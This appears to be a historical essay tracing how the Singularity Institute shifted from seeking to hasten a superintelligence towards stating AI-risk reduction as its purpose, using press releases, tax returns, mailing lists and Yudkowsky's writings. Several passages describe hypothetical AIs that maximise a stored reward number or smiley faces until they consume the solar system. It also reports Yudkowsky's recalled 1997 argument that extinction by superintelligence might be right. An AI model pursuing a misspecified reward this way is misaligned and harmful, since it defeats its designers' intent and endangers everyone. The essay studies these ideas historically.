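The Singularity Institute still hoped to build the world's first artificial general intelligence, an AI as versatile as a human mind. It had two confirmed members of the development team, one of them Yudkowsky, and called finding more a top priority. In June it published *Becoming a Seed AI Programmer* to attract them.

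The institute did not explain what it would do if a careless rival was about to succeed before the proof was ready. The policy would have required it to let the rival go first, although Yudkowsky's older argument for haste would have justified starting without the proof.

### Collective Volition

In the same month, Yudkowsky wrote "Collective Volition", the most alarming text of these years. He posted it on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list for people interested in the Singularity, where it was less prominent than it would have been on the institute's own site. In June, Yudkowsky (2004) told readers of the Foresight Institute's website in *Update to Friendly AI theory* that "Collective Volition" described what a superintelligence was supposed to do "if the Singularity Institute can get it running". He joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume that the entire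 human species was happy with the plan.

The version now in circulation has a later title, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). It divides Friendly AI into three problems. Designers have to keep an AI's goal stable while it rewrites itself, which Yudkowsky thought relatively straightforward in theory. They also have to choose something good for it to do, and specify the goal in a way that does not automatically wipe out humanity, which he called "the hard part".

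Two of his examples show why. If programmers reward an AI whenever it pleases someone, and record the reward as a number, the AI may fill the solar system with machinery for storing an ever larger number. If they train an AI to make people smile, it may learn a goal that tiny smiley faces satisfy just as well, and cover the solar system with those. In both cases the AI does exactly what its goal requires, but the programmers have failed to put what they wanted into the goal.

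Yudkowsky compared this with "the easier problem of wiping out the human species". People could do that by combining methods that happened to work for reasons they did not understand, by letting programs evolve, or by using enough computing power to make up for their ignorance. Even a group with an exact theory of self-improvement could do it by choosing a goal that did not mean what they thought it meant. In 2001 he had believed that anyone capable of building an AI could probably make it Friendly, but he now thought most ways of building one would kill everybody.

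He wanted the AI to work out what people would want if they understood their situation better. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would fulfill his request without helping him. The AI would apply this reasoning to all of humanity and ask what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they would like to be, and had developed further together. It would act where those wishes agreed.

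The agreement would depend on how strong and clear people's preferences were as well as how many people held them, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The AI would need less agreement among people's wiser selves to prevent something than to make it happen, to make it harder for them to impose a particular future. If a young AI could not work out what humanity wanted, it would call a programmer or shut itself down.

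Yudkowsky still thought he was in a race. His plan would work only if the institute finished before "anyone else throws something together" that could improve itself and do nothing else. But he gave no other reason to hurry in his introduction, and did not mention nanotechnology or the people who would die in the meantime.

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, written two years after his first critique, Hibbard (2005) found the new theory an improvement but thought the institute was still ignoring politics. He thought the institute was implying that humanity's only hope was for it to build AI first, which seemed unlikely to him with Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense as competitors. Even if the institute won, he thought the government would take over the project. He also rejected the smiley-face example, arguing that a superintelligent AI should be at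 least as good as a person at telling a human from a drawing.

The last objection rests on a misreading of the example, since the AI could know the difference and still prefer the drawings if its training had given it a goal that drawings satisfied. Hibbard's doubts about the race are harder to answer, because a few underpaid researchers who had promised to wait for a proof were unlikely to overtake organisations that had made no such promise.

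### 3 Laws Unsafe

The institute took its concerns to the general public that summer. The film *I, Robot*, based on Isaac Asimov's stories, was due out on 16 July 2004, and the institute planned a website to go with it, AsimovLaws.com, which it called "3 Laws Unsafe". In the May bulletin, it asked for volunteers to design the site, write for it and help it rank well in searches for the film.

In *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, a press release issued the day before the film opened, Emerson (2004) called the film a chance to engage more people about "the perils and promise of strong AI research", and described the kind of constraints it portrayed as "extremely dangerous" if anyone relied on them to make AI moral. The site would have articles by several authors, weekly polls, a blog and a reading list. Michael Anissimov, the institute's advocacy director, said that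 growing computer power and knowledge of the brain would very likely lead to AI at some point, and that the public needed to be much more aware of the issue.

The popular blog Boing Boing (2004) posted Emerson's announcement on the day the film was released, and the technology site Slashdot also linked to the campaign. The Wikipedia article calls the campaign a success.

Yudkowsky had long opposed Asimov's laws, but in *The Plan to Singularity* he worried that a nervous board might impose them on his own project. The institute now presented them as a danger to everyone. It had also begun preparing the public for the arrival of advanced AI, a kind of work its founders had left to John Smart in September 2000. The campaign warned about one bad way to control AI, and the institute offered its own research as a better one. It did not suggest that anyone should stop or slow down.

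### Dating an institute that was saying both things

The institute described its purpose at least four times between October 2002 and July 2004. The second description in the table is the text that Nova copied, probably from the home page.

| Date | Where | Purpose | Does the institute want speed? | Does it name AI as a danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | "Why Work Toward the Singularity" | To accelerate the Singularity, close the window of vulnerability and protect the Singularity's integrity | Yes | Not directly |
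| By 26 April 2004 | Text quoted by Nova | "creating the Singularity" | It does not say | No |
| 18 May 2004 | End of the bulletin | Friendly AI and "responsible intelligence enhancement" | It does not say | Not directly |
| 15 July 2004 | End of the press release | "ethically enhanced intelligence by creating humane AI" | It does not say | No |

Nova left out part of the text before the sentence about creating the Singularity, and that part could have contained a warning. The bulletin and press release are complete. In both, the institute used adjectives such as "responsible", "safe" and "humane" to convey safety, and then promised progress against disease and other problems. It discussed the danger from AI elsewhere in both documents, but did not say that it existed to reduce that danger. By a strict standard, the institute's description of itself did not yet lead with risk in July 2004.

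In the press release, the institute also says that it "was founded in 2000" to pursue ethically enhanced intelligence. Brian Atkins and Yudkowsky did not mention ethics when they explained its purpose in September 2000. As in *Creating Friendly AI*, the institute was describing its origins in terms of beliefs it formed later.

The change in the institute's position on speed is harder to date, because old pages stayed online beside new ones. In the summer of 2004, a visitor could read on one page that the institute wanted to accelerate the Singularity, and on another why faster computers were bad news. The May bulletin contains both kinds of language, but the extract about accelerating AI comes from the FAQ, which had probably been on the site since October 2002. The institute was evidently still willing to send that extract to supporters, but it did not ask for an earlier Singularity in the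 parts of the bulletin and press release that it wrote for the occasion.

The old wording disappeared from the site only after 2011, at least five years after the executive director had called parts of it out of date. In new writing the change came earlier, with acceleration language declining sometime between October 2002 and May 2004. The argument with Hibbard took place during those nineteen months, but no surviving announcement from the period told readers that the institute no longer wanted to hasten the Singularity.

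## Public statements from the move to California to 2008

The institute gave practical reasons for moving to Silicon Valley. *The SF Bay Area* (Ruby, 2020) quotes a notice from a February 2006 capture of the institute's news page, in which the institute said the move should help it keep in touch with donors and find "team members and additional collaborators". It had been looking for people to build its AI since 2004, so the move served an existing plan. In the quoted passage, the institute did not mention a new purpose or a new view of AI's dangers.

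The institute's purpose could still have changed after the move. Comparing its home, overview and donation pages from before and after February 2005 would be the best test, but a search found no archived copies. The comparison depends instead on press releases and passages that other people copied, which include almost nothing from 2005. The November 2005 encyclopedia article, *Yudkowsky*, opens with the goal of Friendly AI, but the institute may not have written it. If the institute's wording changed between the July 2004 press release and the April 2006 statements, it could have changed before the move or well after it.

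### Kip's question

In April 2006, an argument between Kip and Emerson in the comments on Fight Aging! began with a complaint that the institute's members were too confident of a good outcome. Michael Anissimov replied that everyone was "horribly afraid" of a disaster, and that they spent much of their time arguing that the Singularity was more likely to go wrong than right. Kip asked why, if that was so, they were working to bring it closer.

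Emerson called it absurd to suggest that the institute was determined to make a dreadful event happen. He said it intended to find out whether Friendly AI was viable, and to create one if the research showed that it was. This agrees with the institute's May 2004 policy, which required proof of a good result before starting a dangerous project. Emerson also wrote that people should decide how to spend their time by considering how best to "minimize net existential risk". This is the earliest statement found in which an officer of the institute treats reducing risk as the standard for its work, but Emerson made it in a blog comment while defending the institute against a charge of recklessness.

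Kip accepted that this might be the institute's real goal but could not find it on the website, and asked why people who expected a disaster did not try to delay it, "even for a day". Emerson did not answer. He had already written that someone would probably build a self-improving AI some day, and that people would then have to face the danger. That is a good reason to prepare for AI, but not to hurry, because a later arrival would leave more time to prepare.

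Emerson could have given a better answer by using Yudkowsky's old arguments about nanotechnology and daily deaths. He used neither, which suggests that he no longer thought the institute needed to defend an early Singularity.

Kip concluded that one person's efforts to hasten or delay the Singularity were as futile as one vote in a presidential election. The comparison is weak, because a voter is one of many millions, while the institute believed that only a handful of people were working on the problem.

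### How the institute announced the Summits

On 13 April 2006, the institute and Stanford University announced the first Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the press release to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. Its neutral headline described the event as an exploration of the future of "superintelligence". Todd Davies of Stanford said that some people saw the Singularity as positive and worked to hasten it, while others thought it unlikely or even dangerous. Stanford may have chosen the even-handed tone, since one of its programmes hosted the event. Emerson had written to Fight Aging! to point out that the event was not the institute's own.

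The danger came up in the questions for the speakers. Kurzweil was to discuss how humans would stay in control, and Yudkowsky how people could shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit. Nick Bostrom was to discuss whether superintelligence would help reduce other risks, such as a war fought with nanotechnology. In January 2000, Yudkowsky had based his whole plan on the belief that superintelligence would help reduce such risks.

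The institute organised the second Summit itself, in September 2007. Emerson (2007) announced in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* that the event would address the "promise and peril" of advanced AI, and asked about AI's benefits and dangers and how people should prepare for it. He said that humanity was in "a crucial window of opportunity", with temporary but powerful influence over the outcome. Luttrell (2007) quotes a similar phrase from the Summit's website in *Singularity Summit 2007*, so this was probably the message the institute most wanted to convey.

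In 2002, the institute had treated the "window of vulnerability" as a reason to hurry, because a faster Singularity would close it sooner. A faster Singularity would also close the window described in 2007 sooner, but that would be a loss, because this window was the period in which people could still influence how AI turned out. Emerson's argument therefore no longer gave people a reason to speed AI up, although he did not conclude that they should slow it down, and his purpose was to sell tickets and raise awareness.

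Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, opened his report for *Reason* magazine with the danger, asking whether an AI might keep people as pets or turn the whole Earth, people included, into computing material. About 600 people attended the event he covered.

The third Summit, in October 2008, was titled "Opportunity, Risk, Leadership". The institute did not describe any of the risks in its announcement, which Fox (2008) passed on to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*. The announcement concentrated on whether and when the Singularity would happen. Kurzweil would update his predictions, and Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, would examine whether the idea was plausible. Someone who read only the announcements might have thought the institute was more worried in 2007 than in 2008.

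The institute described itself in each of these releases and in its announcement of the fourth Summit (Singularity Institute, 2009). Because it wrote all of these descriptions for journalists, they are easier to compare than a web page and a technical paper would be.

| Release | What the institute said it was for | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | Pursuing "ethically enhanced intelligence by creating humane AI" | Emerson's press release on "3 Laws Unsafe" |
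| April 2006 | Advancing research on beneficial AI, the Singularity and global catastrophic risks, with the main goal of ensuring "the creation of beneficial AI" | Yudkowsky |
| August 2007 | "the study of safe advanced AI", through research, public outreach and the education of students | Emerson |
| September 2008 | "studying the benefits and risks" of advanced AI | Fox |
| July 2009 | "studying the benefits and risks" of advanced technologies | Singularity Institute |

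In 2004 and 2006 the institute said it wanted a good AI to exist. From 2007 it said that it studied the subject, although its plans for that year still included research and development on self-improving systems. The institute moved to California between the 2004 and 2006 statements, which are fairly similar. The larger change came more than a year after the move, between April 2006 and August 2007. In 2006 the institute still wanted to "accelerate" something, but by then it meant the three fields of research.

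An online bibliography wrongly lists the page *About SIAI* under the year 2000. The bibliography's abstract of the page has wording about risks from "anticipated technologies" that is very similar to the 2006 description, which suggests a date much closer to 2006.

### "The opportunity and the risk"

In 2007 the institute began a fundraising campaign with a new statement of its purpose. It said that humanity would probably create a powerful AI in the coming decades, and that it existed "to confront this urgent challenge - the opportunity and the risk". Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) quotes the appeal, which accompanied a $400,000 matching challenge. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) reported the challenge on 10 May. The institute was still using almost the same words in September, when Schmoller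 (2007) quoted them in a post about its website.

This is the closest available substitute for comparing home pages. In the text that Nova copied in April 2004, the institute was devoted solely to creating the Singularity. Three years later, it assumed that humanity would probably create a powerful AI anyway, and it saw its own job as responding to that. This was close to Kurzweil's assumption of inevitability, which Yudkowsky had criticised in 2002. The institute had just appointed Kurzweil to its board of directors.

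The statement names risk as part of the reason the institute exists, which none of the earlier statements found does directly. But opportunity comes first, and "confront" could mean building an AI, studying the danger or warning people about it. The fundraising had a more specific purpose. According to Boing Boing, the money would support a long-term research programme to develop "safe, stable self-improving systems".

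That sounds like the research programme Yudkowsky describes on his website, a formal theory of how a mind could precisely rewrite itself, including the parts that do the rewriting. He probably wrote some of the page in 2006, since it describes a book as due late that year. He also says there that he no longer considers the theory in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* useful for building an AI from scratch. The institute had described its seed AI design as nearly complete in May 2004. If that design relied on the 2002 theory, Yudkowsky had found the safety problem harder than he expected and had also lost confidence in the part of the project that was supposed to be almost finished.

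The institute also put interviews on its website. Schmoller counted seven, each with a transcript, and noticed that the interviewees ranged from confident to quite cautious about how soon the Singularity would come. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, was among the most cautious. The institute would have had little reason to give sceptics so much space in 2002, when it wanted to recruit a movement, but by 2007 it was also trying to host a discussion and needed respectable people who disagreed.

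Schmoller also recommended the institute's 15-page introduction and quoted a passage that defines the Singularity almost exactly as Yudkowsky had in 2000. The passage lists several technologies that might produce a smarter-than-human mind, but contains no call to hasten them and no warning about them. Boing Boing reported that the institute had released a ten-minute video of interviews, whose speakers included the entrepreneur Barney Pell and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute. A search found neither a transcript of the video nor any post from the institute's blog that year.

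### The chapter on global risk

Yudkowsky's "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" came out in 2008, in the Oxford University Press book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, but he had written much of it by the middle of 2006. On 4 June 2006 he released a version titled "Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk" (Yudkowsky 2006, *Two draft papers*). A later draft is dated 31 August 2006 and describes the state of the literature as of January. His web page for the chapter has a 2007 copyright notice. The chapter is therefore better evidence of his views in 2006 than of anything that happened in 2008.

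Yudkowsky called the June draft "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and asked people to redirect links to it from *Creating Friendly AI*, the institute's main work on safety. Emerson had admitted two months earlier that parts of the website were out of date.

Yudkowsky (2006) argues that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Few people would knowingly press a button that would cause a global catastrophe, but they might press it if they were confident that it did something else.

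He expected people to misjudge AI because of how they understand one another. If a complex adaptation depends on ten independent genes, each carried by half the population, only one individual in 1,024 will have all ten. Evolution therefore cannot build complicated machinery out of parts that most members of a species lack, so humans share the same basic mental machinery. This lets them predict each other by imagining themselves in someone else's place, but they also do this with things that are nothing like humans.

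To show that people picture an AI as a person even when they know it is unlike one, Yudkowsky cited a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil. People who firmly believed that God could attend to many things at once still retold stories as though God did one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories with a superintelligent computer called Uncomp in place of God, and made the same kind of mistake, though less often.

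The mistake matters because possible AIs differ from one another far more than people do. Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. Asking what "an AI" would want is therefore no use, because the question assumes that all AIs would want similar things.

No general method can work out what every possible program will do, but Yudkowsky did not conclude that AI must be unpredictable. Engineers can make a chip that multiplies correctly because they choose a design they understand, just as someone who builds a bridge for 30-ton vehicles has to be sure of only that bridge. He wanted AI researchers to understand their designs this well, but feared that they would work more like alchemists. They might add one working algorithm to another until the program became intelligent, without understanding how the whole worked, and expect it to be friendly.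 He thought that not knowing how to make an AI friendly would do no harm in itself, provided that the researchers knew they did not know.

Yudkowsky also argued that people underestimate what such a program could do because the word "intelligence" makes them think of Einstein compared with other humans. Intelligence is what allowed humans, and not mice, to invent guns, which people overlook when they say that intelligence is no match for a gun. On a scale from an amoeba to a human, he placed Einstein and the village idiot at almost the same point. He thought an AI might be as far beyond Einstein in persuasion, planning and invention as humans are beyond other animals.

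Yudkowsky used a 2001 proposal by Hibbard, an old opponent, as an example of technical failure, in which an AI does not do what its designer meant. Hibbard had proposed that superintelligent machines should have a built-in ability to recognise expressions of human happiness, and should value that happiness. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, with one particular kind of neural network. Hibbard may have been right about the terminology, but a different learning algorithm would not by itself guarantee that the machine had learned to value happiness rather than something that resembled it.

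Yudkowsky had made many of these points before, in 2001 and 2004. The role he gave Friendly AI changed more. In 2000 he had treated nanotechnology as the main threat and AI as the protection against it, but in the chapter he calls Friendly AI a precaution against the global catastrophic risk of AI itself. He had not given up the older idea entirely, since he says on his website that the chapter is about AI as "both a potential catastrophe and a potential solution". The book's editors had asked for chapters on global risks, which also encouraged him to emphasise the danger.

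### OpenCog

In February 2008, the institute announced that it was sponsoring OpenCog (short for the Open Cognition Framework), software for building "beneficial artificial general intelligence". OpenCog would be a free, open-source platform on which researchers could develop and combine AI programs. According to the *February 2008 Update* (2008), it would include a programming language, a fast database for storing knowledge and an architecture into which developers could plug their own algorithms.

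Ben Goertzel, the head of the AI company Novamente, led OpenCog and was also the institute's director of research. Emerson had already called him that in August 2007, so the title did not come from OpenCog, and the institute used it again in September 2008. It is less clear how much the post involved. In a later online discussion, someone from the institute said that Goertzel had never received a salary from it and had long opposed its ideas, and that Emerson had merely thought it would be good to fund one of his projects. Goertzel (2010) recalled that the institute and Novamente both provided OpenCog's initial funding, and that the first code came from Novamente. Whatever the post involved, the institute did pay for work on general AI in 2008.

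OpenCog resembles Aicore, the open-source framework in Yudkowsky's abandoned plan of January 2000. It also looks like the kind of project he warned about in his chapter, because many people would contribute algorithms and combine them, and it would be hard for anyone to understand the whole. The institute promised to enforce good code and a consistent architecture, but Yudkowsky had set the much harder requirement that researchers understand why the finished AI would be safe.

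The institute did discuss safety in the newsletter. It said its staff were heavily involved in analysing the ethics of open-source AI, and that Hibbard would soon give a paper on the subject at a conference in Memphis. Hibbard thought a broad community of developers could provide more oversight than a small, insular team. The institute replied that the open-source approach had "obvious risks" as a system became more intelligent. It expected OpenCog to fall far short of general AI for some time, so the project would not have to face the deeper questions until later.

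That is hard to reconcile with the institute's May 2004 promise to wait for a proof. The institute could argue that the early software was harmless. But it hoped the project would eventually lead to general AI, and nobody can take back open-source code once others have copied it.

Until then, Yudkowsky's views had been a fairly reliable guide to the institute's. He has no role in the newsletter's announcement of OpenCog, and the news about him is that he had spoken at Santa Clara University and was writing a great deal for the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The institute now employed or sponsored people with different ideas about how to build AI safely, and its statements could reflect any of those ideas. Goertzel wrote that the institute's relationship with OpenCog "diminished substantially" when Michael Vassar took over from Emerson.

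### The first statement that puts risk first

None of the statements found from 2008 or earlier makes reducing risk the institute's purpose. The earliest statement found that does is in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), which says that the institute "aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion".

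MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* exists as a web page and a PDF, and the web version is easier to date. Someone later changed the institute's name in it but missed one "SIAI", and several of its references have access dates of 7 or 8 January 2010. By 29 June, GiveWell had described the institute's mission as lowering the risks from AI that leaves "human abilities far behind". The web version uses those words in its opening paragraph, whereas the PDF has "human intelligence far behind", so GiveWell was probably quoting the web version. If so, the institute put it online between January and June 2010.

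The paper presents Friendly AI as the institute's "primary approach to reducing AI risks", so building a good AI had become a means to that end. It also says researchers could look for safe ways to copy human brains into computers, a technology Yudkowsky had ruled out in 2000, model how AI might develop, or find ways for countries to cooperate and avoid an arms race. Whoever was most willing to give up safety for speed might win such a race. Yudkowsky and his co-authors still thought, as he had in 2001, that a treaty restricting AI would be very difficult to enforce, but they now recommended other measures besides building AI first.

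The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) has a gentler mission statement, "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society." The institute could fulfill this mission even if nobody ever built such an intelligence, whereas its April 2006 goal of ensuring the creation of beneficial AI required someone to build one.

The rest of the plan supports this reading. The institute listed safety first among its values and called itself the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. It planned to solve problems in the theory of Friendly AI, estimate the level of risk, and find more researchers and money, but it did not plan to build an AI. It also intended to redesign its main website, where it still described its purpose as accelerating the Singularity.

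## What the tax returns say

Most American charities must state their purpose in a yearly return, Form 990, to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The institute answered the same question for the same reader each year, so its answers should be easier to compare than a mailing-list message and a press release.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency and Financials* lists a tax return for every year from 2000 to 2022. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the nonprofit database of the news organisation ProPublica, starts with 2001. It offers the returns up to 2009 for download but has no data extracted from them. A search for the purpose statements of 2000 to 2008 found only one phrase, quoted second-hand.

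### The question and who answers it

The IRS (1994) told small organisations filing Form 990-EZ, the short version of the return, to state their "primary exempt purpose" and describe what they had done to further it. The exempt purpose is the aim that entitles a charity to pay no income tax. On the full form, the IRS now asks for the organisation's mission "or most significant activities", so a charity can say what it does without saying why.

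The charity writes the answer on its tax return itself, often with an accountant's help. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, lists the chief financial officer and a paid preparer in Idaho. In the early years the institute had only one or two employees, so Yudkowsky or a director is more likely to have written the answer.

Charities have good reasons to copy last year's answer. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, points out that the IRS can use the answer to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission and deserves its tax exemption. A new purpose might raise new questions. Copying also saves work. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 and Form 990-EZ* (2000) estimated that just preparing and sending the short form took more than 12 hours, and the full form nearly 23.

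The institute's recent returns give an outdated statement of its purpose. For 2024, the year it began arguing for a halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI, it gave its purpose as ensuring that the creation of such intelligence "has a positive impact". This is almost the mission statement of its 2011 strategic plan. Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research*, a page on a website that compiles data about nonprofits, has a longer version, in which the institute undertakes to do research, raise awareness, advise people and, "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". The page has the institute's present address, so the text probably comes from a recent return. If so, the institute was apparently still telling the tax authorities that it might build a superintelligence while it campaigned against building one. The text lists "leasers", presumably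 a misprint for "leaders", among the people to be advised, which suggests that nobody had read it closely for some time.

New wording in a return is therefore good evidence that someone at the institute had changed the purpose, or at least the description of it, by the time of filing. It is hard to tell from a return that kept the old wording whether anything had changed.

### A phrase from the return for 2000

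*LessWrong*, an encyclopedia article about the online community Yudkowsky started, says he founded the institute in July 2000 to "create a friendly, self-improving artificial intelligence", and a footnote credits the phrase to the institute's Form 990-EZ for 2000. If the footnote is right, safety was already part of the institute's stated purpose in the earliest return it could have filed.

But the institute would have prepared its return for 2000 in 2001. A charity whose year ends in December has until mid-May to file, and in 2000 the IRS introduced a form for requesting an automatic three-month extension. The institute has often filed later than that. Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives filing dates of 14 November 2016 for the 2015 return and 13 November 2019 for the 2018 return. If the institute was as slow in its first year, it filed after publishing *Creating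 Friendly AI*. Even if it filed early in 2001, Yudkowsky was already writing the book.

The phrase fits 2001 much better than 2000. In 2000, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that the institute would build a superintelligence, and he did not mention friendliness. The return describes the same task but adds friendliness as a condition, much as the institute's other 2001 statements do. It does not mention hastening the Singularity or name AI as a danger.

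The article has weaknesses as a source. Its editors were still working on it in December 2018 or later, are openly hostile to Yudkowsky, and leave out the other founders. But they also quote the institute's return for 2009, so at least one of them had probably read some of the filings, and a critic would have had little reason to invent such a favourable description.

The institute may not have had to file a return for 2000, though it could have chosen to. Under the rules of the time, a charity in its first year was exempt from filing if it had received, or donors had pledged, $37,500 or less. That might explain why ProPublica has no return for that year, but its collection may also not go back far enough.

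The institute's application for tax exemption would be better evidence of its founding purpose than any return. Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* on 8 April that the institute had become a public charity, so the application must date from before then, perhaps from 2000. If it contains the word "friendly", the institute's formal purpose included safety earlier than its surviving messages suggest, and Yudkowsky's answer to the Extropians was only a shortened version of that purpose.

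Yudkowsky's messages to supporters about the exemption suggest the opposite. In a message sent before it arrived, he listed it as the first step. The institute would next work out the design in enough detail for engineers to start on it, and then raise money, hire the engineers and begin. He did not list making the AI safe as a separate step, though he might have considered it part of the design. When the exemption came through, he wrote that the world had moved "just a little closer to the horizon", presumably meaning the Singularity.

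### The years that follow

Most of what is known about the later returns comes from *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a volunteer's review of whether the institute deserved a donation. The volunteer had no connection with the institute and had never given it money, but concluded in favour of donating. The review covers the returns for 2002 to 2009 and has no data for 2000 or 2001. It is about money, so it does not quote the purpose statements.

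| Year covered | Form | Purpose statement | Other evidence from the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 990-EZ, according to *LessWrong* | "create a friendly, self-improving artificial intelligence" (second-hand) | None found |
| 2001 | Not known | Not found | None found |
| 2002 | 990-EZ | Not found | Research grant to Yudkowsky |
| 2003 | 990-EZ | Not found | Research grant to Yudkowsky |
| 2004 | 990-EZ | Not found | Research grant to Yudkowsky; about $32,450 left at the end of the year |
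| 2005 | 990 | Not found | Yudkowsky still paid by grant; about $72,000 spent on programmes |
| 2006 | 990 | Not found | Yudkowsky on a salary; donations rise sharply |
| 2007 | 990 | Not found | Singularity Summit reported at $101,577 |
| 2008 | 990-EZ | Not found | Spending exceeds income |

The 2000 phrase and the recent statement are more than twenty years apart, so they don't show which year the wording changed. The institute replaced "create" with ensuring that the creation of such an intelligence goes well, and made building one something to do only "as necessary". It also added raising awareness and giving advice. The institute doesn't call AI dangerous in either version.

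A few hints suggest when the longer version was written. The institute used the word "humane" of the AI it wanted in July 2004, and "stable" of its research on self-improving systems in May 2007. The text on Siviq could date from around those years, but people can keep using favourite words for a long time. The return for 2009 is stronger evidence. In it, the institute described the LessWrong website as an introduction to, among other things, problems that people must solve "in advance of the creation of provably human-friendly powerful artificial intelligence". This agrees with its 2004 promise to wait for a proof. But the passage describes one programme, and the institute could have written it without changing the purpose statement.

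Reading the Singularity Institute's tax returns for 2001 to 2008 in order would probably show when its aim changed. Willison did this for OpenAI, copying its mission statement from each return from 2016 to 2024 and storing the versions so that readers could see every edit.

The change of form can mislead anyone comparing the returns. In 2000, a charity could use the short form only if it took in less than $100,000 during the year and had assets of less than $250,000 at the end. The institute moved to the full form for 2005, the year in which it supposedly changed its purpose, probably because it had outgrown the short one. Any fuller account of its work in that return could be due to the extra questions. For 2008, the IRS had temporarily raised the limits to $1 million in receipts and $2.5 million in assets, so the institute's use of the short form that year does not show that it had shrunk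 to its old size.

### The grants to Yudkowsky

From 2002 to 2005 the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants. In its returns for 2002 to 2004, it justified the grants as paying for work "of unique relevance and value" to the Singularity, to AI or to Friendly AI. Since any one of these was enough, Yudkowsky could have spent the whole year designing a seed AI without considering safety and still have met the description.

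*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* and "Collective Volition" show that Yudkowsky did both kinds of work in those years. The grants paid for his time on both, so the amounts cannot show when his priorities changed.

Yudkowsky was an officer of the institute, and a charity that makes grants to its own officers invites suspicion, so the institute noted in its returns that it had used no public funds for his grants. This is hard to reconcile with its May 2004 bulletin, where it asked supporters to help pay him a "subsistence salary". The institute may have kept that money separate from the grants, not counted gifts made specifically for him as public funds, or copied the note from an earlier return.

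In 2006 the institute began to report his pay as salary. That looks like a bookkeeping change, since he was doing the same job. The institute's spending on officers rose sharply that year, but so did donations, mostly because of a few large donors.

The figures may be unreliable. According to its return, the institute began 2006 with $95,105, but the volunteer calculated from the previous year's figures that it should have had $165,284. The $70,179 gap is close to the $72,000 of programme spending reported for 2005, and the volunteer concluded that the institute had left most of that spending out of its 2005 accounts.

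The volunteer also listed what the institute had done each year. The entries for 2005 include Yudkowsky's chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks* and talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford, at a life-extension conference and for the Terasem Foundation. This lends some support to the common account, because the institute was evidently explaining the danger to outside audiences that year. But the list is incomplete and has no entries before 2005, so it cannot show that such work was new.

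### What the Summit cost

The institute reported spending $101,577 on the 2007 Summit, more than three times what it had left at the end of 2004. It spread the cost over several parts of the return, so no single line shows the total for comparison with, say, a line for research.

The institute charged for the 2007 Summit, although the volunteer says the Summits were free until 2008. Emerson advertised tickets at $50 and said that such an event would normally cost hundreds. The volunteer's own account of the returns supports Emerson, since the institute first reported programme income in 2007 and all such income came from the Summit. Even if all of the roughly 600 attendees had paid, tickets would have brought in only $30,000, and the institute would have had to find the other $71,577 elsewhere.

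It could afford to do so because it had become much richer. In 2007 the investor Peter Thiel gave it $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, a total of $323,000. The Summit cost nearly a third of that.

The institute's spending shows that its work had changed. Its founders had left conferences to John Smart in 2000, but by 2007 the institute was losing money on one.

Inferring a motive from the spending is much harder. The institute might hold a conference to recruit engineers and donors who would bring the Singularity sooner, or to warn people about AI. Emerson said that the price was low so that more people would come and learn about the issue, which suits either purpose. A lack of spending on engineers also does not prove that the institute had stopped wanting to build an AI. In 2001 it wanted to hire programmers but could not pay them, and its tax return would have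 looked much the same if it had given up the idea.

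## Later accounts compared with the documents

In September 2008, Yudkowsky wrote a series of blog posts about the mistakes he had made when he was younger. He meant the posts as lessons in how clever people defend wrong ideas, but they are also the fullest account found from any founder of how he came to fear AI. He wrote about his earlier selves as if they were other people, calling them "Eliezer1997", "Eliezer2001" and so on.

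Yudkowsky was recalling events from six to twelve years earlier and did not fully trust his memory. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he wrote that people who had been there had already corrected him once, and added, "I'm not really sure what order they happened in, let alone what year." He also said that he could not stand reading his old writing, so he probably did not check his dates against it.

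### What Yudkowsky remembered believing

According to one of the posts, reprinted on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996 and knew at once that he would spend his life creating one. He did not think anyone needed to give the AI good goals, because he believed a superintelligence would work out what was right better than any human could, and then do it.

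In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he reconstructs the argument he used in 1997 to prove that people should build a superintelligence:

1. Either life has a meaning or it does not.
2. If it does not, every outcome is worth zero. This possibility adds nothing to the expected value of any action, so people can ignore it.
3. If it does, people are still arguing about what the meaning is, and the problem is probably too hard for them.
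4. People therefore need a superintelligence to solve it.

He also had an answer for anyone who said the superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He argued that either doing so would be right, or nothing was right or wrong, in which case building the superintelligence could not be wrong either.

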